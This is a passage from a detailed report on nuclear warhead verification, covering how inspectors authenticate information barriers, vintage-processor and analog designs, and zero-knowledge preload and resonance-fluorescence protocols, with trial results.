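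Vavrek and colleagues are much less confident about such protection. They assume that a host with the resources of a state can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection, and they regard certification as a prime opportunity to tamper. Kouzes and Fuller offer a partial answer. If a camera watches a sealed enclosure, the host has to deceive the seal and the camera at the same time, by two separate methods. But the camera is in the host's building too, so the inspector also has to authenticate it.

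The inspector can check the software directly, but cannot rely on the device's own report of what it is running. A common way to check a file is to compute its hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Tolk (2007), in *Cryptography for Information Barriers*, pointed out that an altered computer could display the hash the inspector expects, or the expected result of a digital signature check.

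His remedy was a keyed hash. The inspector enters a key of his choosing, the device computes a string from the key and its software, and the inspector compares this string with the one a trusted machine produces from the same key. The correct answer changes with every key, so a host that does not know the key in advance cannot store the answer. In Sandia's instruments, the inspector enters the key on a handheld keypad and compares the result with one obtained earlier from an identical processor whose software he knew to be correct. A copy he has drawn and examined could serve as the trusted machine. He can often run the check without opening the enclosure.

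A correct answer shows that the device holds the agreed software, but not whether its chips contain a hidden switch. Vavrek and colleagues add that hashing the source code would miss changes to a program's settings or external software libraries.

Their own method tests the whole instrument. The inspector runs it with randomly chosen settings before handing it over, repeats the same sequence when he gets it back, and looks for differences larger than chance would explain. In a trial with a gamma-ray detector and 100 measurements, they detected both alterations they had planted. The trial used a caesium source, so it would have missed a switch triggered only by plutonium or uranium, as they acknowledge. They also think the method may have limited use with information barriers, which output only one to six bits. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control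 Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* includes a follow-up paper from January 2026 on comparing one detector with another.

### What the laboratory can find

The calculation also assumes that the laboratory finds every alteration. MacArthur and colleagues think that an inspector with enough time and access could work out exactly what the hardware and software in a finished device do.

Two of the methods on Tolk's list, anonymous purchase and comparison with a trusted "golden copy", are meant to make this easier. He would also buy compilers anonymously. He suggests buying enough processors and memory chips at the start for the whole inspection programme, preferably from a single production lot, because identical chips are easier to compare. Anonymous purchase works well for mass-produced parts but is much less useful for a chip made specially for inspections, since the maker knows who the customer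 is.

A Russian team from VNIITF, a nuclear weapons laboratory, worked with Tolk on the limits of such examination. In *Trusted Processor*, Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007) conclude that an examiner with complete documentation will inevitably find a hidden switch in software, because he can check it instruction by instruction. They do not think this is true of hardware, because the available documentation does not show how the silicon inside a chip is actually arranged. They suggest buying chips on the open market from different makers, which conflicts with Tolk's advice to use a single lot. An altered chip is easier to spot among good ones from the same lot, but if someone has altered the whole lot, the copies will all match. Buying from several makers makes it less likely that every chip has been altered, but the chips are harder to compare.

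If the laboratory can miss alterations, the host should alter more copies. Suppose the laboratory finds an alteration only half the time. With ten copies and one examined, altering all ten raises the host's best chance of success from 28 per cent to 50 per cent. With four examined, its best chance rises from 11 per cent to about 18 per cent. If the laboratory cannot find the alteration at all, the host can alter every copy and is certain to succeed. An error that both sides overlooked in the joint design would have a similar effect, because it would be in every copy, including the golden one.

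### The price of copies

Random selection uses up devices, because a copy sent to the laboratory never returns to use. An inspector who takes apart four copies on each of ten visits needs 40 copies for the laboratory alone. Supplying that many would be hard for a machine like the AVNG, with its shielded room and 164 helium-3 tubes, but much easier for a mass-produced part, including the AI chips that some proposals would sample.

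MacArthur and colleagues therefore suggest building the instrument from modules and choosing modules at random instead of whole machines. Their example is a neutron detector made from six polyethylene slabs. Modules are cheaper to duplicate and easier to ship home, and the laboratory has time to examine a complicated module if it is small. Modules should not be too small, though, because small items are easier to lose track of. Examining modules separately leaves the assembled machine untested. In *Authentication Procedures*, a report by American laboratory specialists, Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) warn that parts that work correctly alone may not work correctly when connected.

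They also expected the cost of authentication to rise faster than the confidence it gives, and thought that confidence could approach 100 per cent but never reach it. The draw follows this pattern, since going from 10 copies to 100 reduces the host's minimum chance by nine percentage points, but going from 100 to 1,000 reduces it by less than one. MacArthur and colleagues wrote in 2012 that random selection could become cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody understood well how it worked in practice.

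### A host that means to cheat

MacArthur and colleagues assume that both sides are "officially and unofficially committed" to the treaty, and their proposal does not cover other cases. Vavrek and colleagues assume instead that the host has the means, motive and opportunity to cheat.

The steps of the proposal depend on the host's commitment to different degrees. Joint development needs it, because an unwilling host can delay meetings, withhold documents or veto one design after another. The random draw is meant for a host that cannot be trusted, but it still needs some cooperation, because the inspector can draw only from copies the host has agreed to certify, in a building the host lets him enter. A host that does not want an honest draw could reject copies on security grounds or report that a chosen device had broken, and it might have a good reason for refusing to explain.

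The draw may still deter a host that values the treaty. Kouzes and colleagues advise the inspector to estimate, before choosing authentication methods, how likely the host is to try each kind of deception and what the host would lose if caught. They also think that hiding some of the methods from the host would help deter it. If the host alters one copy out of ten and the inspector examines four, the host is four times as likely to be exposed as to succeed. A government that wants the other side's warheads dismantled would probably find those odds unacceptable, but one that already intends to leave the treaty and needs only a few months of concealment might accept them.

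## Building the device from old or very simple processors

A random draw protects the inspector only if his laboratory can find an alteration in the copies he takes home, and an alteration in a chip is the kind it is most likely to miss. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a modern information barrier probably contains chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to show. The inspector's task would be easier if the chip were simple enough to check completely, or so old that its makers could not have planned to corrupt it for an inspection.

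The 6502, a processor from the 1970s, has both advantages. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a working information barrier built around it. According to a Princeton University article (2019), the same chip ran early home computers and arcade games such as Pac-Man.

### Small enough to read, too old to corrupt

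The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while processors from the early 1990s have millions and today's have billions. Enthusiasts have built a working replica from individual transistors, and others have photographed the chip at high resolution and drawn its complete circuit from the pictures. An inspector could therefore compare a 6502 with a public drawing of how its silicon should look. The Russian specialists at VNIITF had complained that nobody has such a drawing for modern chips.

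Using an old chip addresses the risk that its manufacturer sabotaged it. Nobody in the 1970s could have designed a hidden switch for a warhead detector whose hardware and software did not yet exist. Kütt and Glaser think it implausible that the chip has a flaw, deliberate or accidental, that has gone unnoticed for forty years and would also defeat such a detector.

They also argue that a chip with so little processing power leaves hardly any room for a hidden switch. This is less convincing, because producing a false result takes very little computing. A program that always reports a match would be shorter than one that actually checks for it. The small size helps mainly because the inspector can read all the code. The barrier's software takes up about 4,000 bytes, or perhaps 2,000 instructions, which one person could study line by line.

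### How the machine compares two items

The prototype, IBX II, is an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s with two added circuit cards. It uses a sodium-iodide crystal, which flashes when a gamma ray strikes it. A photomultiplier turns the flash into a voltage pulse whose height indicates the gamma ray's energy. One card supplies the photomultiplier with high voltage. The other holds the peak of each pulse and converts it into one of 256 values, and the processor counts the pulses at each value.

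The machine takes about 50 microseconds to handle each pulse and cannot register another during that time. Kütt and Glaser expect about 2,000 gamma rays a second from a warhead one metre away. At that rate, a second gamma ray arrives before the machine has finished handling the first in 9.5 per cent of cases.

The machine also calibrates itself using welding rods containing thorium, which surround the crystal and emit gamma rays of a known energy, 2,614 kiloelectronvolts. The program finds the peak from these gamma rays and rescales the whole spectrum so that the peak falls at that energy. The machine ignores gamma rays below 150 kiloelectronvolts, which a host could easily shield.

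A measurement ends after 262,144 counts. The program then merges the 256 channels into 12 broad energy bands and compares them with the template. If *Mᵢ* is the measured count in band *i* and *Tᵢ* is the template's count, the program calculates

χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*,

adding up all 12 bands. The result is zero for a perfect match and about 12 for two items that differ only by chance. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 for their tests, which allows the bands to differ from the template by roughly 2 per cent on average. They call this value arbitrary. The parties to a treaty would have to negotiate it, because genuine warheads of one type differ slightly in manufacture and age.

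Ending each measurement at a fixed count creates the side channel Tolk warned about, because the time taken depends on the item's count rate. An item that gives 2,000 counts a second takes 131 seconds, and one that gives 1,500 takes 175. The host could prevent this by delaying every result until the same elapsed time, but the inspector would then lose a clue that an item is a smaller piece of the same material. The program mainly compares the shapes of two spectra, and a smaller piece might have a similar spectrum but take longer to measure. The welding rods would contribute a larger share of its counts, but the resulting difference in the spectrum might be small.

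### What the trials showed

Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source as the reference item and made the fake by adding a weak caesium-137 source to the same cobalt. They measured each item 150 times, taking two to three minutes per measurement, and the χ² values fell into two clearly separate groups. In a separate test, the Apple's spectrum was essentially identical to one from a modern commercial system, because the crystal, not the computer, limits the resolution.

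The trial supports the claim that a 1970s processor can do the calculation, but gives only a rough idea of the error rate. Even if the machine made no mistakes in 150 measurements of a valid item, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 2 per cent. The template was also unusually good, because Kütt and Glaser averaged 150 measurements to make it. Inspectors would probably record a template in one or a few measurements, so it would vary more. Like the first British and Norwegian tests, the trial was also limited by its use of cobalt in place of warhead material.

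### The earlier open-source barrier

In 2015 Kütt, Glaser and their colleague Malte Göttsche had tried to earn trust by publishing the design of their device, the IBX. The abstract of their *Information barrier experimental* (2018) notes that the developers of most earlier prototypes had not published their designs in detail, which made the devices difficult to trust. The IBX used a small commercial computer called the Red Pitaya. Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser (2016), in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, put the total cost at 700 dollars, low enough for outsiders to build one and look for weaknesses. They hoped the IBX would support contests like the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. In the 2015 contest, the code was for an imaginary information barrier.

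The IBX also compared a cobalt source with the same source plus a little caesium, which added about 7 per cent to the count rate. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In 50 one-minute measurements of each item, the average gap was 0.004 for the valid item and 0.016 for the fake, each with a spread of 0.003. Kütt and colleagues set the threshold at 0.010 and reported that the device identified valid items reliably. But if the spreads are standard deviations and the results follow a bell curve, the device would misjudge about one item in 44, which is too many for an inspection of 100 warheads.

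Anyone can read the IBX's own software, but the manufacturer has not published the full design of the Red Pitaya's circuit board or processor. An inspector who read all the published code would still rely on a chip he could not check. The Apple replaced that chip with one whose circuit anyone can study. Kütt and Glaser compare the processors in several barriers, and the table shows four of them.

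| Barrier | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| American prototype demonstrated in 2000 | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| British and Norwegian barrier | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | custom |
| IBX | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in software |

### What age does not cover

A chip's age rules out planned corruption by its original maker, but the inspector first has to establish that the chip is old. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, and a state could easily make new ones that look old. A genuine old chip may also have passed through many hands. The 6502's current manufacturer estimates that total production may have reached ten billion, so buying one anonymously would be easy. But the seller could not give the inspector a chain of custody going back forty years.

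Kütt and Glaser therefore plan to check chips against the known circuit with high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or to confirm their age or origin directly. The inspector could run the microscope test on randomly chosen copies. The scan would have to be fine enough to detect any modern components added to the circuit, which can be more than a hundred times smaller than the 6502's features of about 8 micrometres.

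The processor's age does not protect the rest of the machine. The two cards are new designs, and the detector is a standard modern product. The high-voltage supply is a modern commercial module, which Kütt and Glaser chose mainly for safety and say they could replace with separate parts. If someone altered the pulses before they reached the 6502, the processor would handle the false data correctly and give a false answer. A test of the whole instrument, like the one Vavrek and colleagues tried, could reveal such a change.

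The host would also object to the Apple's eight expansion slots and floppy disk drive, and to the prototype's routine for saving spectra to disk for testing. MacArthur and Wolford had warned against this kind of unneeded function. Kütt and Glaser suggest a smaller computer that does only this job, with a few lamps instead of a monitor. They are also considering putting the program and the template on punched cards, so that people could see what the machine had stored. But both sides could read a punched card, so the host would still have to keep the template away from the inspector.

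### Circuits with no processor at all

Kowitt and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, went further and built a barrier without a computer. It has about 500 ordinary parts, mostly resistors, capacitors, diodes and single transistors, each large enough for an examiner to X-ray, test or cut open.

The circuit counts neutrons from a beam. Uranium isotopes absorb neutrons strongly at particular energies, and slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so a neutron's arrival time reveals its energy. When the source fires a pulse of neutrons, a capacitor begins to charge at a constant rate, and its voltage serves as a clock. Two comparators, which switch when the voltage reaches set levels, open and close an agreed time window. Outside the window, the circuit sends the detector's signal to ground, so nothing records it. Inside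 the window, it counts the neutrons and shows the total on a row of lamps. In a trial, the counts from two windows distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, representing the genuine item, from plates of depleted uranium, representing the fake.

The raw signal passes through only 15 parts, so the host can concentrate on those when looking for a leak, while the inspector can check the rest against the same short list. But the inspector sees actual counts instead of a yes or no, and these could still reveal something about the item. Kowitt and colleagues hide that information by putting a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, which is partly why the electronics can be simpler.

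Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could substitute a part during manufacture or shipping, and that their study does not cover the detector, the high-voltage supply, the cables or the neutron source. They adjust the time windows with a digital oscilloscope and disconnect it before the measurement, so both sides would need to be sure that the windows were set correctly and stayed that way.

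### Simplicity as a rule of thumb

Sandia has tried to simplify the instrument by dividing it into small modules. In *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) propose that each module should do one simple job, work without help from the others and pass data in only one direction, so that a later module could not send instructions to an earlier one. The processor would have little power or memory, and its program would sit in a separate unit that inspectors plug in. Inspectors could test the modules with common equipment such as oscilloscopes and multimeters. This design reduces the risk of a hidden switch but does not remove it, because the processor still receives the spectrum, as the AVNG's measuring computer did.

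Sandia also took part in the Portal Monitor for Authentication and Certification project, whose name describes the aim of the monitor that Britain and the United States had begun to design together. Sandia's public listing for *Findings from the Portal Monitor for Authentication and Certification (PMAC) Project* (Weber, Swift and colleagues, 2019) gives no abstract or results, so the project adds little public evidence for simple devices.

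The laboratory's designers also want flexibility, because negotiators may change the permitted measurements late in the talks. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) describes a device for several uses. A reprogrammable device saves the cost of designing a new one for each treaty, but the inspector has to confirm each time that it is running the agreed program. A single-purpose machine avoids this check but becomes useless if the negotiators change the job.

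Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, describe simplicity as one of several rules of thumb for designing barriers, and say they know of no theory behind these rules. Their calculation shows that even a single valid/invalid lamp can leak. In their example, an item contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to hide which of the two it is. The barrier reports "valid" if the count rate in one energy band falls within an agreed range. The secret is at most one bit, and with a badly chosen range the lamp could reveal nearly 0.8 of a bit to an inspector with the most revealing prior knowledge. For example, an inspector who already knew that the container held either a genuine yttrium item or a fake made with cobalt would learn from "valid" that it was yttrium. A narrower range leaked very little. Using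 an older processor would make no difference, because the leak comes from the answer the barrier was agreed to give.

### How much computing the method allows

Comparing a template takes so little computing that the 6502 has capacity to spare. The whole program needs less than 1,500 bytes of working memory. Attribute measurements require more computing, but the British and Norwegian barrier calculated its plutonium ratio on an 8-bit chip running at 16 MHz. Although that chip is modern, the result suggests that fairly simple processors can handle at least some attribute measurements.

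Neutron measurements would be harder for the Apple. The AVNG estimated plutonium mass by counting neutrons that arrive in groups, often within tens of microseconds of each other. A machine that is busy for 50 microseconds after each pulse would miss many of them. Designers could add separate counting circuits, but both sides would have to check those too.

The approach fails for much larger calculations, so it cannot replace the complex chips used for AI. Modern processors get their speed from having billions of tiny transistors, which also make them hard to inspect. Connecting a thousand 6502s would not help much, because the inspector would have to check all the wiring and every chip, with over four million transistors in total.

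A simple chip could still do the last step, such as comparing a result with a threshold, after a complex computer had done the rest. An American barrier from the mid-2000s, the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System, worked this way. A computer running Windows XP acquired the data, and a small 8-bit chip controlled the output. The host could check the chip closely for leaks, but the inspector still had to trust the Windows computer that supplied the chip's data.

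## Measuring warheads without ever recording the secret

The AVNG, the British and Norwegian barrier and the Apple IIe all record a secret measurement and then hide it. Both sides therefore have to examine the machine closely, and the inspector cannot take it home once it has measured a warhead. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a measurement that never contains the secret. The host loads the detectors in advance with counts that exactly make up for the radiation the warhead blocks. A genuine warhead then produces a blank picture, which the inspector can see in full.

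### Proving a claim and nothing else

An ordinary proof usually explains why a claim is true. For example, writing 8,633 as 89 × 97 proves that it is not a prime number, but also reveals its factors. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. Such a proof is an exchange in which the person checking the claim (the verifier) makes random choices that the person proving it (the prover) cannot predict.

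The designers of the warhead protocol explain it with marbles in a paper in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's workshop proceedings, *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014). Alice claims that two cups hold the same number of marbles, but she wants to keep the number secret. Suppose each cup holds 37. She privately puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets, so that a cup and a bucket together make 100. Bob decides at random which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles and finds 100 in each bucket.

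Bob learns nothing about the number 37, because he would have counted 100 whatever the number was. He could have written down "100 and 100" before he arrived. Roughly, cryptographers call a protocol zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced the whole record of an honest exchange by himself.

Bob is still right to be convinced, because he chose which cup went into which bucket. If the cups held 37 and 40, Alice could prepare buckets of 63 and 60 so that both totals came to 100, but she would have to guess his choice in advance. Half the time she would guess wrong, and Bob would find 97 in one bucket and 103 in the other. If they played five times, Alice would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection.

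### Filling in the shadow

In the warhead version, the cups are warheads and the marbles are neutrons. A generator sends neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts through an item, and detectors behind it count those that get through. The resulting radiograph, a shadow picture like a medical X-ray, would reveal the warhead's design. The host therefore gives each detector a preload, a number of counts it holds before the inspection starts. The preload is an agreed maximum, the count the detector would register with nothing in the way, minus the count expected at that position with the warhead in place.

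Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection would run:

1. The two sides agree on the maximum count, the statistical test and the reference item, for example a warhead the inspector has picked from a deployed missile.
2. The host makes a batch of detectors and measures how sensitive each one is. The inspector chooses which to use and can take the others home to check.
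3. In private, the host radiographs its own items from many angles and at several neutron energies, and prepares a set of preloaded detectors for each item.
4. The inspector names an angle and an energy, and the host brings out the matching sets.
5. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which item, including the reference item.
6. Both sides watch the exposure, each with its own instrument to measure the neutron beam, and then count what the detectors hold.

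If all the items match, every detector should show the agreed maximum, apart from random variation. The inspector can repeat the test at the same angle or choose another.

Suppose one detector has a maximum count of 5,000, and a genuine warhead lets 800 neutrons register there. The host preloads the detector with about 4,200, so the exposure brings the total to about 5,000. Counts of random events like these vary by roughly the square root of their average, so the inspector sees 5,000 ± 71. The inspector would see the same if the secret count were 300 instead of 800 and the preload were 4,700.

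Suppose the host presents a dummy that lets 1,100 neutrons register. With the same preload, the total averages 5,300, which is 300 too high, or about 4.2 times the normal variation. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about once in 40,000 measurements.

### Why the preload has to be noisy

The host could not safely load exactly 4,200 counts every time. The total would still average 5,000, but only the 800 neutrons that came through the warhead would vary at random. The spread would be the square root of 800, about 28, instead of 71. An inspector who measured 100 identical warheads could square the spread of the results and estimate the secret count as 800, give or take about 110.

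The host avoids this by letting the preload vary in the same way as a real measurement, which it can do by exposing the bare detector to the neutron source for a suitable time. Counts of independent random events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the square of the spread) equals the average. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so a preload averaging 4,200 plus a measurement averaging 800 has exactly the same distribution as an unobstructed beam averaging 5,000 counts. The inspector could therefore generate his result from a table of random numbers, just as Bob could write down his in advance.

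*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, proposed an earlier way to hide the count, using detectors that would keep only its last three binary digits and so return to 0 after 7. The host would set a pair of detectors to the same random starting value, one for the reference item and one for the inspected item. If both started at 5 and the measurement added 4, both would end at 1. Neither result alone would reveal the count, but the two would match. To check that the host had set the pairs honestly, the inspector could open nine pairs out of ten and use the last. This design needed a detector that nobody had built, while the 2014 version needs one that only has to add.

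### What a cheating host can expect

A host with a dummy would preload one set of detectors for the reference item, with 4,200 counts in our example position, and another for the dummy, with 3,900. If the inspector puts each set behind the item it was made for, both totals come to about 5,000 and he suspects nothing. If he swaps them, the dummy gives 5,300 and the reference item 4,700, and both are plainly wrong. The host therefore gets through one round about half the time, and through ten rounds in a row with a probability of 1 in 1,024.

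It could also compromise by loading 4,050 into both sets. Each total would then be wrong by 150, or 2.1 times the normal variation, which might pass as chance. But the errors are always in the same direction for the same item, while chance errors tend to cancel. After four rounds, the dummy's total would be 600 above the expected 20,000, again 4.2 times the normal variation. A real array would also have many detectors, and the dummy's totals would have to look normal at every one.

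Philippe and colleagues work out the general case for *n* items, one of them the reference. Let *β* be the chance that a dummy passes the statistical test when it meets the wrong preload. The host does best if it has either a single dummy or nothing but dummies apart from the reference item, and its chance of escaping one round is then at most

1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*).

With ten items and *β* = 0.1, this is 19 per cent. A host that faced five independent rounds would escape detection about once in 4,000 attempts. The draw among copies of a device also left the host a one-in-*N* chance, which examining more copies could not reduce. Here the inspector can reduce the chance by adding rounds, because each one needs only new preloads.

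The formula, and therefore the 1 in 1,024 figure, assumes that the inspector has chosen an angle and an energy at which the dummy looks different from the reference item. Philippe and colleagues assume that at least one such combination exists for every dummy, but the inspector does not know which. If only one view in twenty revealed a well-made dummy, most of his rounds would have no chance of detecting it.

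### A trial with bubbles

The detectors also had to count neutrons without electronics. The protocol's designers pointed out in 2014 that a saboteur could change how a transistor behaves by altering the impurities in its silicon, and that examiners could not reliably detect this. So they chose tubes of gel containing microscopic droplets of a liquid heated above its boiling point. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble that stays in place. The bubbles accumulate as more neutrons arrive, and gamma rays do not produce them. Putting the gel under pressure for about ten minutes turns the bubbles back into droplets.

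Philippe and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory with seven of these tubes in a row. They built the items from 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel and hid them under an aluminium hood. Bubbles in a crowded tube hide one another in photographs, so the team reached the maximum of about 1,200 bubbles per tube by adding up ten exposures of about four minutes each.

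Each item's score was the sum of the squared errors at the seven positions, with each squared error divided by the variance expected at that position. A matching item should score about 7.

| Item under the hood | Score | Chance that a matching item scores at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
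| One steel cube removed | 88 | about 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last dummy is the most informative. Philippe and colleagues say the parties might accept 1.3 per cent as a detection, but they recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for results like this. An alarm threshold at that level would give about a 73 per cent chance of at least one false alarm among 100 genuine items. Longer exposures would better distinguish genuine items from dummies like this one.

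How long the measurement must run depends on how much the dummy differs from a real warhead. Simulations for the 2014 workshop used the British Test Object, a model containing about 8 kg of tungsten. Removing or replacing a large part of the metal could be detected with a maximum of 1,000 counts. When 7 per cent of the tungsten was replaced with lead in one place, detecting the change 95 per cent of the time took 32,000 counts.

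Secrecy is harder to keep at higher counts. In the trial, a simplification in the calculations caused errors of up to 2 per cent in the preloads, which were too small to notice among 1,200 bubbles. With a maximum of 32,000, a 2 per cent error in a preload of 27,000 would be 540 counts, three times the normal variation of 179. The image would then be uneven in a pattern that followed the shape of the host's preload, and so of its warhead. A host that agrees to a more sensitive test must therefore prepare its detectors more accurately.

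Another reason the trial was not perfectly zero-knowledge is that its statistical test used the reference item's count, which a real inspector would not be allowed to know. The test divided by the expected variance, which was twice the maximum plus the reference item's count because calibrating the tubes and radiographing the reference item added noise. Philippe and colleagues explain that both sides can reduce this extra noise as far as they like with longer calibration runs. The divisor would then be the public maximum.

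### Telling one isotope from another

Fast neutrons show where heavy metal is, but they pass through different heavy metals similarly. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, point out that a host could replace the weapons-grade plutonium with depleted uranium or reactor-grade plutonium. The Princeton group had planned for this by adding detectors beside the item to catch neutrons from fission. Replacing uranium-235 with uranium-238 halves the rate of fission caused by the beam. Reactor-grade plutonium would hardly change that rate, but it emits many more neutrons by itself, which the side detectors could count with the beam off. The 2016 trial did not test any of this.

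In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed using nuclear resonance fluorescence, which identifies isotopes directly. Each isotope absorbs gamma rays at a few very precise energies and then re-emits them. When a gamma-ray beam with a broad range of energies passes through a warhead, its isotopes remove some of the rays at exactly those energies.

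The beam then strikes a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. The foil re-emits whatever is left at those energies, and shielded detectors measure only the foil's emissions. A thicker layer of plutonium in the warhead weakens the foil's plutonium signal, but so does a thinner foil, and the inspector cannot tell how much each contributes. He compares the signals from the reference item and the inspected item, using the same foil for both, and the two should agree. Kowitt and colleagues later put a uranium foil in their neutron beam for the same reason.

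Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tested the method. Their stand-in for a warhead was a plate of depleted uranium about 3 mm thick between two layers of plastic that represented the explosive. The dummy had lead instead of uranium, matched in mass per unit area to within 1 per cent, so an ordinary radiograph would probably have missed the substitution. They also made a version with twice as much uranium, and dummies in which lead replaced half or all of that uranium. The table shows how much each object differed from the genuine one, in multiples of the expected random error.

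| Object measured | Difference in the uranium signal |
|---|---|
| Genuine object, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
| All uranium replaced by lead | 7.9 |
| The same dummy, measured again | 9.8 |
| Double thickness, all replaced by lead | 10.7 |
| Double thickness, half replaced by lead | 4.6 |

Each measurement took around an hour. Vavrek and colleagues suggest an alarm threshold of 3 if the inspectors' priority is to catch dummies, and 5 if it is to avoid accusing an honest host. At a threshold of 5, the half-lead dummy would have passed. The genuine object's 1.7 came mainly from day-to-day changes in the beam, so inspectors would need a steadier beam to use a low threshold safely.

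Measuring real warheads would take much longer. They are several times thicker than the test objects, and the useful signals from uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker than those from uranium-238. For the hardest design the researchers considered, plutonium inside a uranium casing, the figures imply about 15 months of continuous measurement on the equipment they used. They propose a dedicated facility, costing about 5 million dollars, with a beam 200 times stronger and 30 detectors instead of three. It would take 15 to 20 minutes to measure a uranium design and about five hours to measure that plutonium design. Both times are for a single angle, and inspectors would need several angles to exclude a dummy with the right materials in the wrong shape, which the experiment did not test.

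This method also gives up some secrecy. The inspector sees the whole spectrum of gamma rays, including several signals from each isotope, and might combine them to work out the warhead's contents. The proposed remedy is to put plates of the same materials, of secret thickness, in the beam, so that he could at most find an upper limit on how much of each material the warhead contains. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is not zero-knowledge and say that the next vital step is to study what the rest of the spectrum reveals. They also suggest electronics that discard everything except one signal per isotope, which would be a small information barrier that both sides would also have to check.

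Hecla and Danagoulian tried to combine the strengths of the two approaches. They proposed using a beam of slow neutrons, which plutonium isotopes absorb at characteristic energies, and placing in it a metal mask that is thick where the plutonium core is thin and thin where the core is thick. The mask serves the same purpose as the preload, but uses metal instead of added counts. In simulations, 100,000 neutrons were enough to expose reactor-grade plutonium, and a compact accelerator could supply them in about 12 seconds. The picture of the core and mask matched that of a plain plate within the random error for the same number of neutrons. A longer exposure would reduce that error, so the two pictures might then no longer match. The host would also have to remove the core from the warhead first, behind a curtain.

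### What the inspector still has to trust

These methods all show that two objects match, so they depend on a genuine reference item, as any template system does. Vavrek and colleagues suggest the usual remedy, which is to pick a warhead at random from a missile on active duty during an unannounced visit. They add that a complete solution would need classified knowledge of how a country keeps custody of its stockpile, and they leave the problem open.

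Hecla and Danagoulian propose the same kind of visit, but the inspectors and the host then keep the chosen warhead in joint custody. The inspectors can also use the same secret-preserving method to compare warheads from several missiles with one another. A host could defeat this only by arming many of its missiles with identical dummies, which would weaken its deterrent. This argument is strong for warheads on deployed missiles, but it does not apply to types that the host keeps only in storage, including many of the short-range weapons that a future treaty might cover for the first time. Someone also has to keep the reference item from being swapped for as long as the treaty uses it, in a building that belongs to the host.

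The detectors are easier to check than an electronic instrument. The inspector takes spare tubes home before the inspection, as he would with spare copies of a device. After the measurement he can also choose used tubes, have the bubbles removed and expose them again to see whether they still count correctly. An electronic barrier cannot be tested this way once it has measured a warhead. Retesting would reveal a tube that always shows about 5,000 bubbles whatever passes through it, but it would be less useful against a tube whose response changed only under the conditions of the inspection. How easily bubbles form depends on temperature, for example, so the inspector also has to know the room temperature.

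The method still uses some electronics, including the neutron generator. In the 2016 trial, a commercial reader photographed the tubes and software counted the bubbles, though Philippe and colleagues checked the results by eye on large prints. The designers argue that inspectors can examine such equipment freely because it never holds a secret.

The inspector does not examine the preloads before the measurement and relies on his random choice to expose a false one. The host must therefore fix the preloads before it learns his choice and must not be able to change them afterwards. Detectors can hold their counts for hours or days, and both sides would have to watch them until the measurement. A device chosen by a random draw poses the same custody problem, but over a much longer time.

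The host also has to trust the inspector. In a mathematical zero-knowledge proof, a verifier who breaks the rules still learns nothing. The physical version lacks this guarantee, and Philippe and colleagues assume that the inspector follows the procedure and works in view of both sides. He may count the bubbles but may not measure how radioactive the tubes have become. Neutrons make the tube material slightly radioactive, and this radioactivity fades with time, so a careful measurement could presumably separate the recent exposure from the older preload. The 2014 paper had described the detectors as no longer holding sensitive information after a measurement. That seems true of the bubble counts but not of the tubes, so the host probably could not let the inspector take used tubes home for unlimited tests.

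An honest host also loses its protection if it makes a mistake. If it brings out the preloads for the wrong angle, the image will show the inspector part of the warhead. The designers count this leak as an advantage when the host is cheating, since a dummy and its preload may give away real secrets. They suggest a fail-safe against honest errors but do not say how it would work. Any device that checked the image before the inspector saw it, and blocked it if it revealed secrets, would be an information barrier.

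### Measuring how much leaks

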